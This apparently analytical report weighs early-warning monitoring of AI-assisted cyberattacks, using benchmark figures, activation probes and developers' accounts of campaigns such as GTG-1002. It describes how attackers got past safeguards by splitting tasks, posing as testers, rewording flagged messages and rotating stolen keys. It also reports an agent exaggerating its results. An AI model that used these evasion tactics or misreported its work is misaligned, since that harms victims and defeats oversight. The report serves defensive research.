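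An early flag counts as an indicator only if it is more likely during a campaign than otherwise. The *StepShield* detector fired on bad runs only 1.1 times as often as on clean ones. In the harm-window benchmark, the monitor that reads the whole log for overall intent flagged 89% of harmful traces before the window opened, and only 8% of harmless traces at any point. This monitor's early flags are therefore strong evidence, at least when the alternative is ordinary work like the everyday multi-step tasks in the harmless traces. A penetration tester's preparation would look much more like an attacker's than those tasks did.

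Researchers can make this distinction clear by reporting early flags separately, as *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does in its study of models that pick up harmful behaviour during training. Its standard scoring counted five alarms as false positives, but all five came from training runs that later crossed the danger threshold.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) goes further by making advance warning the aim. Its monitor is closer to a stage tracker than the monitors tested on divided tasks. It places an agent at one of five risk levels, based on the data the agent has read and the tools it has used, and calculates the chance of a violation within the next few steps. It detected 95% of violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. The violations were accidental leaks by agents doing office work,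 and the test set had only 72 runs.

The type of task may explain most of that success. Agents caused a violation in all 100 communication tasks and in 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every task of the first two types at its first step would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). It would be about as accurate as the monitor and raise the alarm earlier, without using any information about what the agent did. A long average warning time is therefore evidence of a good monitor only if the outcome could not be predicted from the task alone.

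The right scoring also depends on what happens after the flag. If software can block the agent's next command, a flag at message 67 can stop the theft at message 68, and a flag at message 14 may interrupt a harmless user. An analyst who has to find and telephone a victim needs the flag at message 14. In the Marlow Freight case, the harm window would open on Monday evening, when the agent began to explore the firm's network. The alarm on Tuesday morning would earn full credit, although the warning reached the firm 14 hours after the theft began, and there would be no credit for the alarm over the password stealer 200 hours before the theft.

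Not every early flag is worth acting on. On a real service, where campaigns are rare, a monitor that flags 10% of harmless traces would raise far more false alarms than analysts could check. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit on the false-positive rate to 2%, no threshold met it for five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type.

### When the model refuses

Pramod and colleagues also copied harmful traces up to a chosen point and had the agent refuse to go on. If the agent refuses at $E$, it never does anything harmful, so they count any flag as a false positive. The monitor that reads only the current message flagged 28% of these traces, and the researchers' own action prompt flagged 47%. Both reacted to the preparation, not the refusal. The monitor that judges overall intent flagged 95%. It usually gave the refusal itself a very high score, because declining to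 help with apparent fraud also confirms that the requests look fraudulent.

These are false alarms for someone deciding whether to stop the agent, and they use up time that analysts could spend on real attacks. But they may be correct as judgements of the user, since the same person wanted the phishing e-mail sent in both versions of the trace and can take his draft to another model. The two judgements need separate scores, much as Isak and Dressman want to keep intent separate from capability.

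### From messages to days

None of these experiments measures time. The InnovateCorp attacker's requests could arrive within ten minutes or over a month, and the trace would be the same. A warning ten messages ahead might therefore give an analyst a week, or too little time to open the file. To convert positions in the trace into lead times, a researcher would need timestamps from real use and the date the victim was first harmed.

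A trace is also much simpler than a campaign. It contains the whole attack, in order, in a single log, and the agent always succeeds unless the researchers make it refuse. A real attacker may use several accounts or do part of the work with other tools.

The start of the window is uncertain in the decomposition traces because a language model, Claude Opus 5, chose it. A model from another company independently labelled 40 of these traces and picked the same message in 27. Most of their disagreements were over whether an action was harmful at all. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces, so the researchers left these out of the timing results. Gemma 4, which wrote the agent's side of every trace, had seen the attacker's final goal and sometimes acted on it too soon. When the researchers hid the goal from Gemma 4 in 50 traces, one of the monitors caught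 about as many as before.

The attackers in these traces don't respond to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues did let a model reword the agent's messages in 40 decomposition traces that a monitor had caught, with up to five attempts at each. The model never got more than two of the 40 past the monitor, but it could not change what the agent did. A live attacker who learned that drafts set off the alarm could write the e-mail elsewhere and ask the agent only to send it. The monitor's first chance to flag the attacker would then come when the harm window opens, too late for an early warning.

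## What developers' records of live use show

The attackers in the experiments followed scripts, and the researchers knew which logs were harmful. A developer's records cover the activity of real attackers, but usually not the outcome of their campaigns. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published their analysis of banned accounts, for which they created the ARiES score. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues call it the clearest public account so far of what attackers ask a model to do, in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* (2026).

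### How Anthropic chose and described the accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts during the year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK.

Each account's activity was summarised, and the techniques in the summary were extracted and matched to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

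The selection probably favours attackers who used agents, because an agent's log contains far more detail than a chat. This may partly explain why 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Common signs and telling signs

Most of the accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks, and few had used it to move around inside a victim's network:

| Sign | Share of the 832 accounts |
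|---|---:|
| Any form of defence evasion, such as bypassing security software | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or tampering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program's process | 30.3% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

The common signs, defence evasion and preparatory work, were about as frequent among the accounts with the lowest risk scores as among those with the highest, so they were poor guides to how dangerous an account was. Movement through a network was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that showed it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Stealing stored passwords, logging in to other machines remotely and packing up collected data were three to five times as common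 among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

Two traditional measures of an attacker tracked risk little better than the common signs did. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Squaring these figures shows that each measure accounts for less than 8% of the variation in risk. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Counting suspicious techniques would therefore be a poor way to decide which attacker to investigate first.

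This is a problem for early warning because the more informative signs appear late. Monitoring for movement through a network could have found at most 54 of the 832 accounts, and only after the attacker had broken in. At Marlow Freight, even an alarm at the agent's first step on Monday evening would have left only about as much time as the response took, which was 75 hours. Monitoring for defence evasion could have found about 702 of the accounts, many of them presumably earlier, but would have given analysts little help in choosing among them.

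The ATT&CK labels also don't reliably show how far a campaign has advanced. Collecting data normally happens near the end of an intrusion, yet more than half the accounts showed it. One likely reason is that the label can apply to writing a program that will collect data later. The Marlow Freight thief asked for help with his password stealer five days before he sent the e-mail. If an analyst labelled that request "collecting data from a machine", a stage tracker would place him inside a network he had not yet entered. To avoid this, the analyst would have to record whether the model wrote code for a technique or carried it out against a live target.

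### How far the risk score can be trusted

Anthropic designed the score, and Claude grades one of its components, the user's technical skill. The researchers did not compare the scores with an outside measure of danger, such as the number of victims or how much money they lost.

The link between network movement and risk is also partly circular. ARiES gives up to 30 points for actual or potential impact, and an attacker who has moved through a victim's network has already had some impact. The gap of about 10 points could come entirely from that component. Guru and colleagues checked whether technical skill was distorting the results and found that removing it barely changed the ranking of accounts, but they published no similar check for impact.

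Agentic coding tools and programmatic access earn more points in the risk score than chat does, yet users of all three had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Users who only chatted must have scored more points on other parts of the score. Perhaps Anthropic needs clearer evidence of intent or harm before it bans someone who only chats, which would make the chat accounts in the sample unusually serious cases.

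The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, the share would have grown even if attackers had not changed.

A small change in the scores can also produce a large change in a category's share. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about 6 points would move the share above a fixed cut-off from 33% to 56%. The changes in technique were fairly small too. Searches for user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. These figures fit a gradual move towards work inside victims' networks better than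 a sudden jump in danger.

### No harmless accounts and no dates

Guru and colleagues compared banned accounts only with one another. Their results can help a developer tell serious attackers from minor ones, but not attackers from harmless users. Without a comparison group of harmless users, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate or precision of any of these signs.

The missing figure matters enormously. Suppose again that 100 of a million accounts are running campaigns, and that they show defence evasion and network movement as often as the banned accounts did. The precision of each sign then depends on how many harmless accounts show it:

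| Harmless accounts that show the sign | Precision of defence evasion | Precision of network movement |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46% | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 89% | 39% |

Defence evasion is 13 times as common as network movement among the banned accounts. Network movement is therefore better evidence of hostility only if defence evasion is more than 13 times as common as network movement among harmless accounts. That may well be the case, because many programmers have reasons to obscure code and few have reasons to move between servers using other people's passwords. But penetration testers do both, and Anthropic could find the real figures only by applying the same labels to a sample of accounts it has not banned.

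The study compares two halves of a year but doesn't give the dates of an account's first suspicious request, the first alarm or the first harm to a victim, so readers can't calculate a lead time from it. It also can't supply the daily probabilities for a stage tracker, because it records only whether an account ever showed a sign.

Bans also affect what the records show. Suppose 100 attackers all intend to use Claude inside a victim's network, and Anthropic bans 90 of them while they are still writing malware. The records will show network movement for only 10% of them. The 6.5% in the study could therefore mean that few attackers want this kind of help, or that Anthropic often bans them before they ask for it.

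Anthropic's records don't include attackers who never used Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated groups may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. However, Cardiet and colleagues note that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, where victims can't see it but the developer sometimes can.

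### Orchestration as a signal

Movement within a victim's network may become less useful as a marker of the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic describes the signal as "already eroding" because more accounts now use Claude for work inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues therefore recommend looking at orchestration, which is how an attacker uses scaffolding (the code and tools around a model) to have the model carry out a series of steps with little human input.

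Guru and colleagues' main example is GTG-1002, the espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable counts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's higher score to the way the attackers connected Claude Code to penetration-testing tools. Claude ran the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to try next, while people kept control of the most consequential decisions.

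ATT&CK has no entry for an agent acting unprompted. The techniques are the same whether a person finds a password and types the command to use it on another server or an agent does both on its own. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, almost inevitably, because the researchers had looked for techniques it contains. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE and developing detectors for long runs of autonomous actions, an agent's own choices about where to move next, and the use of attack tools through connectors.

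A developer might see signs of orchestration before the attacker starts moving through the target's network. GTG-1002's agent scanned internet-facing services before it got inside, so there was autonomous activity to detect at the reconnaissance stage. An attacker who asks the model to help write the scaffolding would give the developer an even earlier sign.

The evidence for this signal is still thin. Guru and colleagues don't count how many of the 832 accounts showed orchestration, so the argument depends heavily on one exceptional case. Coding agents are also built for orchestration. A programmer may ask an agent to fix a bug and leave it to read files, run tests and try again for an hour. The developer can't judge hostility from the number of steps taken without a person unless it also considers what the steps do and whose systems they affect. Even then, a penetration tester may build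 much the same scaffolding as an attacker.

### Probes inside Gemini

Studies of banned accounts cover months of past activity, whereas a live detector has to classify requests as they arrive. A second language model can read everything, but this can take almost as much computation as running the first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation and that Google has put into use. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while processing text. Because the model already produces these numbers, the only extra computation is running the probe.

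The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The probe gives a score to each token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and then combines the scores into one for the whole input. The method of combining them turned out to be critical. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and there are $n$ tokens, two simple choices are

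$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j,\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_j s_j.$$

Suppose an attacker puts a 20-token request into a million tokens of harmless code. Each token of the request scores 5 and the rest score 0. The average is only 0.0001, so the probe misses the attack. The maximum is 5, but a single odd token in harmless code could produce the same result. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes averages over windows of 10 tokens and uses the highest one. In this example the attack still scores 5, while a lone odd token scores 0.5. (The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token.)

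The test results followed this pattern. A simple averaging probe caught less than 1% of attacks hidden in very long inputs. One probe that used maximum scores caught all of them but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The selected probe caught 97% and flagged 1.2%. The table compares it with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor that reads the text:

| Test set | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
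|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **False-positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Recall** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 86.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | 36.7% | 73.8% | 86.5% |
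| Attacks hidden in very long inputs | 0.9% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 29.5% | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | 52.4% | 57.5% | 79.4% |

These results come from tests, although the harmless coding requests include samples of real traffic. The selected probe flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Many of the security requests were easier to recognize as harmless than a penetration tester's work, such as questions about past breaches and reviews of code for weaknesses.

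Even the low false-positive rate on ordinary requests would produce many false alarms. If 100 of a million requests are attacks and the rest are ordinary coding, the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, a precision of 1.3%. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second automated check, but not if an analyst must review each one.

Google's researchers also tested such a second check. The probe clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone. They also report that combining the two can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the accuracy advantage is less certain than the cost saving.

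In calculating overall error, the researchers gave a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security request. These weights make sense for a filter that interrupts people. A developer could use a lower threshold to record a flag in an account's history without interrupting the user, because a false alarm there would not affect the user unless other evidence accumulated.

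The selected probe missed about a quarter of the conversations that gradually become malicious, which are the most relevant to early warning. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag an agent's run partway through, so their results don't show how early in an attack it would raise an alarm. They also examined only inputs and left the model's own output to future work.

### From a flagged message to a flagged account

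OpenAI's public documents describe more of the steps between a suspicious message and a decision about its author. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, according to its *Cyber Safety*, sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. It expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure in that document.

By March, OpenAI had replaced this arrangement for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to that model's system card, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model classifies the response. The categories include low-risk dual use, such as education; high-risk dual use, such as complex exploitation and large-scale scanning; and harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or data from someone else's systems. This classification determines whether the user can see the response.

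These categories describe how harmful a response could be, not the stage of a campaign. An account whose flags pass a threshold receives a deeper automated analysis and sometimes a human review. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It may also act on dual-use work if it sees malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". Escalation is the closest this process comes to an ordered-stage method, but the card doesn't explain how OpenAI measures it. The threshold is a simple form of signal fusion and, like any count, it can overstate the evidence, since ten flags on a penetration tester may all come from the same job.

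OpenAI can monitor accounts this way only if it knows whose activity it is seeing. Some companies build products on its models, so thousands of people may send requests through one account. These companies can attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that OpenAI can tell their users apart. Other customers have agreements under which OpenAI retains none of their data. If these customers have not joined its programme for verified defenders, OpenAI relies on blocking individual messages and can't have people review their past conversations.

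The system card gives no recall or false-positive rate for the monitor. It reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking avoided unsafe output in 97.8% of a set of difficult cyber cases taken from real use. That figure measures the model's behaviour rather than the monitor's accuracy, and OpenAI warns that the cases don't represent normal traffic.

In July, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's activations as it writes. If they detect likely harm, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue, according to the security company NeuralTrust. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. The company says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models.

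The tenfold increase in blocked requests doesn't show that recall improved tenfold. If the earlier safeguards had caught half of all harmful requests, catching every one would only double the number blocked. The rest of a tenfold rise would have to come from more attempts, a wider definition of potential harm or more false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures can inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

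OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a further change. For accounts that the company considers higher risk, the new model refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitors review more context. This is a sensible way to use a weak early signal. Suspicion about the password stealer would be too little evidence to close the Marlow Freight thief's account, but enough for the monitor to review his later sessions together. When his agent began to explore the firm's network the following week, the monitor would assess that activity alongside the earlier request.

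OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate is different from a detector's recall, since a model can refuse a request without anyone flagging the account. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed jailbreak tests use prompts written to defeat earlier models, which therefore do worse on them. *Path to Astra* warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to security, but does not say how often.

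Anthropic also blocks some prohibited activity as it happens, such as ransomware development and mass data theft. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has updated its classifiers and probes to look for techniques associated with high ARiES scores, but they give no recall or false-positive rate for them. Mishcon de Reya reports that Fable, one of Anthropic's models, passes flagged security questions to a weaker model. In the firm's own tests, security professionals triggered these safeguards during routine work that would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable. If it deleted everything after that, a monitor could not link an attack to tool building six weeks earlier.

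Blocking an attacker can make it harder to warn the people he plans to attack. Refusing to help him build his tools may delay an attack, but it also lets him know that someone has noticed him, and he may take the rest of his work elsewhere. Passing him to a weaker model gives him less help while leaving the developer a chance to learn whom he plans to attack, but the developer would have to be confident that the weaker model could not help him much.

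The stages of an attack do influence where developers place these safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to use the kill chain and ATT&CK to find the steps at which AI would help an attacker most, so they can concentrate their protections there. This requires a general idea of how attacks proceed, which is much easier to obtain than an estimate of how far a particular user has got.

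### Verified access for defenders

Developers have begun to ask security professionals to identify themselves, which provides some of the evidence that the requests alone can't. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Daybreak programme now has more than one level of access. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that can block legitimate defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. The Next Web reports that the conditions for access include identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google restrict access to their most capable cyber configurations.

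If legitimate testers verified themselves, the remaining suspicious accounts could be much more likely to belong to attackers. In the earlier stage-tracker example, 1,249 testers and 45 attackers produced the same evidence, so the probability of a campaign was only 3.5%. If 90% of those testers verified themselves and no attacker did, about 125 testers would remain alongside the 45 attackers, and the probability would rise to about 26% with the same detector.

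The benefit depends on who signs up. Students, hobbyists and testers at small firms may not qualify or may not want to give their details, and their work would look more suspicious once most professionals had moved to verified accounts. Attackers would also have a strong reason to steal a verified account. If two of the 45 did, they would be hidden among about 1,124 genuine testers whom the developer had good reason to trust, and they might face fewer safeguards.

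An identity check also doesn't establish that a network's owner has agreed to a test. A qualified tester can attack a company that never hired him, and his requests would look like those from any other job. To rule that out, the developer would have to identify the target from the log, reach someone there, and confirm that the company had agreed. Identifying the target and reaching someone there took 45 hours in the Marlow Freight case.

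## When developers noticed real campaigns

Anthropic's study of banned accounts lacks the dates needed to calculate a lead time. Developers' reports on single campaigns give more detail on timing and what the companies did next.

Anthropic labels each attacker with a number and the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. Anthropic (2025) announced in August that it had "recently disrupted" GTG-2002, a criminal operation that used coding agents inside victims' networks to steal data for extortion. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations.

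The September 2026 report from Anthropic adds five detailed cases from the period between December 2025 and August 2026:

- GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation against governments, diplomats and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
- GTG-50014 covers several criminals who probably belong to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it.
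- GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who attacked companies and looked for unknown flaws in security products.
- GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking thief who moved from hotel booking platforms to AI companies.
- GTG-50029 is a French-speaking "hacktivist", or politically motivated hacker, who attacked European parties, media and think tanks.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believes they built it with AI.

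| Campaign | AI use began | First alarm | Furthest stage reported | Victims harmed before it was stopped | Accounts banned | Victims told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 (extortion) | Not stated | Cause not stated; identified in June 2025 | Extortion | Yes | Date not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-1002 (Chinese espionage) | Not stated | Mid-September 2025; the attack's "sustained nature" | Data theft | Yes, a handful | Over the next ten days | In the same ten days, "as appropriate" |
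| GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | Not stated | Not stated | Data theft | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-50014 (ShinyHunters) | Not stated | Not stated | Extortion | Yes | Date not stated | Yes; date not stated |
| GTG-10007 (Chinese-speaking group) | Not stated | Not stated | Data theft | Yes | Date not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-50020 (AI companies) | Not stated | Not stated | Extortion | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
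| GTG-50029 (hacktivist) | In use by spring 2026 | Not stated | Publication of stolen data | Yes, at least 14 | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI-built zero-day (Google) | Not stated | Google's analysis of exploit code | Tool building | Possibly none | No account known | Software's maker told; date not stated |

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every 2026 case and informed authorities and industry partners where appropriate. "Not stated" means Anthropic's account of that campaign doesn't include the information.

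No row gives dates for both the first alarm and the first harm, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a lead time for any of these campaigns. GTG-1002 comes closest, but Anthropic gives no date for any of the campaign's break-ins.

### Which campaigns get published

Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gives no overall figures on how much misuse it detects. Readers therefore can't tell whether these campaigns are most of the serious ones or a small fraction.

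This kind of selection can make early warning look either less or more effective than it is. Suppose that 100 attackers use a developer's model. The developer stops 50 before they harm anyone, catches 10 after a breach and misses 40. A campaign that ends while the attacker is still debugging makes a dull case study, so the developer might publish only the 10 breaches, and early warning would appear never to work. If the developer published all 60 campaigns it knew about, it would appear to stop five in six campaigns in time, although the true figure is half.

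Companies may also disclose fewer cases. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. He expected some of the press to report only that criminals had used Claude, without mentioning that the public knew about it because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody rewards or requires it.

### What raised the alarm

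Of the seven Anthropic campaigns, only GTG-1002 has a public hint about what led to its detection. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. According to Anthropic, the deception worked long enough to launch the campaign, and then the "sustained nature" of the attack triggered detection.

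That sounds like account-level monitoring, but the phrase is too vague to be sure. Anthropic doesn't say whether a classifier or an analyst noticed the activity first, how long it had been going on, or what distinguished it from a long penetration test.

Two features of the traffic might have helped Anthropic notice the campaign. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and it gave Claude far more data than Claude wrote in reply. Anthropic cites both as evidence that the agent was working by itself and analysing stolen material, but does not claim that either led it to detect the campaign. A developer could measure both without judging the content of any request. They would be weak evidence of hostility, though, because a security tester with the same automated tools would also work at that speed, and a program that summarises contracts also reads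 far more than it writes.

No company says that a method based on ordered stages raised the alarm in these cases. Anthropic uses stages to describe the campaigns after the fact, with six phases for GTG-1002 and a sequence from finding credentials to making money for GTG-50014. Google combined several weak signs in its zero-day case, but it used them to judge whether AI had written the code, and it was already looking into the case because of the criminals' plans.

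Anthropic is more open about how it finds propaganda than about how it finds cyber intrusions. In the influence operations section of its September 2026 report, it says it will explain how it found each operation, and it credits a tip from INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project with exposing a Russian one in the Central African Republic. It gives no such account for the cyber cases, though outside tips may have started some of those investigations too.

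One of Google's 2026 cases began with an outside discovery. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and follows the model's instructions about where to tap. Google Threat Intelligence Group later disabled the attacker's assets. Unless the attacker is testing on their own phone, requests from malware like this reach the model's developer only after someone's phone is infected. The developer could still use those requests to protect other people, because the malware Google examined contains a fixed prompt that a detector can look for.

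### How far the attackers had got

In all seven Anthropic cases, the attackers harmed someone before the company stopped them. The first alarm may have come before the harm in some cases, because an analyst could already have been reading an account's history when the first theft took place. Anthropic's descriptions of the campaigns don't separate what it knew on the first day from what it learned later.

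Counts of victims also need care. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the Russian campaign as having "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared in the spies' plans and reconnaissance as well as in live attacks. Anthropic reports that one of the spies' tools gave them e-mail from at least eight organisations. The difference matters because a warning can most help organisations that an attacker has listed but not yet entered.

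The hacktivist's records show how large that group can be. He tracked 42 organisations and got inside at least 14, so up to 28 were on his list but not breached. With an early enough warning, all 42 could have known that he was interested in them.

An agent's log can also make an attacker seem further along than he is. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. Developers have to check too, because a stage tracker that relies on the agent's claim to have an administrator's password will place the attacker inside a network he may not have entered. The output from the target's machines is better evidence than the agent's summary of it. Anthropic says its investigation validated only a handful of intrusions among the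 roughly 30 targets.

In other respects the attackers made their campaigns easier to follow, because they saved their progress between sessions. The experiments on divided attacks assumed that a new session starts with little or no knowledge of earlier ones, but that would be inconvenient in a campaign lasting weeks. GTG-1002's agents kept files on the services they had discovered, the passwords they had stolen and the progress of the attack, so that they could resume after an interruption or hand the work to another operator. GTG-10007 kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next, and GTG-50020 kept a file for each target.

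When an agent opens one of these files at the start of a session, much of the campaign's history enters the developer's log at once. A monitor that reads only that session could see far more than it could in the experiments, and an analyst might learn the campaign's stage and target together. But GTG-1002's framework gave small tasks to sub-agents that never saw the larger plan, while other software kept track of the attack. To benefit from the files, a monitor would have to examine the coordinating sessions and connect the sub-agents to them.

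Google's 2026 reports describe more activity from before a break-in. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance, tricking people and developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. In May, it wrote that a group called APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. This pattern is conspicuous and appears while attackers are still building their tools, when a warning is most valuable, but the prompts concern software flaws rather than particular victims. Google doesn't say when it first noticed the prompts or whether APT45 later used the exploits.

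### Hours to break in, days to respond

Anthropic gives two examples of how GTG-1002 divided the work between Claude and people. The first runs from scanning a target to exploring its internal services, and took Claude one to four hours and a person two to ten minutes. The second is the theft of a database, which took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. An attacker who did one right after the other would need about 3 to 10.5 hours, plus any time spent finding passwords and moving between machines.

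The other reported durations vary from hours to weeks:

| Event | Duration |
|---|---:|
| **Attacks** | |
| GTG-50014: from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| GTG-50014: theft of over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| GTG-50020: attacks on roughly 30 AI companies | About 4 days |
| **Response and continued access to AI** | |
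| GTG-1002: Anthropic's investigation, with bans and notices | 10 days |
| GTG-50014: attacks that used one stolen AI key | About 3 weeks |
| GTG-50029: a campaign run entirely on stolen AI keys | A month |

Anthropic never gives the time from the first malicious request to the first alarm, so the lower half of the table doesn't measure how fast it detects an attack. The ten days began when Anthropic noticed GTG-1002. It banned accounts as it found them, so the first bans may have come on the first day. The three weeks may have ended because Anthropic noticed the misuse, the key's owner cancelled the key, or the criminals moved to another one.

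Even with those doubts, the gap is large. Three weeks is 504 hours, or 168 times as long as the takeover of the cloud systems. In the Marlow Freight example, the developer needed 8 hours to confirm the alarm, another 22 to act and another 45 to find and reach the victim. With the same delays, a developer alerted at the start of the 34-hour token theft would have closed the account after 30 hours and reached the victim 41 hours after the theft ended.

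People were still involved at a few points in GTG-1002's attacks, approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Their reviews took only minutes, so a developer would need software to intervene while the agent waited for permission.

The attackers' target files could save some of the 45 hours spent finding and reaching the victim, because a list of named targets shows the developer whom to contact.

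### Stopping the attack in progress

Banning an account ends an attack only if the attacker can't continue without it. Several of these attackers had prepared for the loss of an account, or happened to be protected against it. The ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-50020 stole AI keys from their victims and moved their own work onto them. The hacktivist's software rotated among stolen keys, so his requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. Banning one key would have cut off a paying customer and barely hindered the hacktivist. A refusal may achieve just as little. The propaganda operation against Japan's prime minister in OpenAI's 2026 report apparently went ahead without the model's help.

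Rotating accounts also defeats any monitor that scores each account separately. Grouping requests by content, as Brown and colleagues did in 2026, is better suited to detecting attackers like these.

A ban also doesn't remove what the attacker has left on the victim's systems. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude created a hidden user account so that the attackers could return, and Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams. The hacktivist hid a small control program among a website's font files and tampered with the victim's backups, so restoring the site from a backup would have brought the infection back. Only the victim can clean up such a system, but a developer's logs may show where to look, so a warning can be useful even after the attacker has taken the data.

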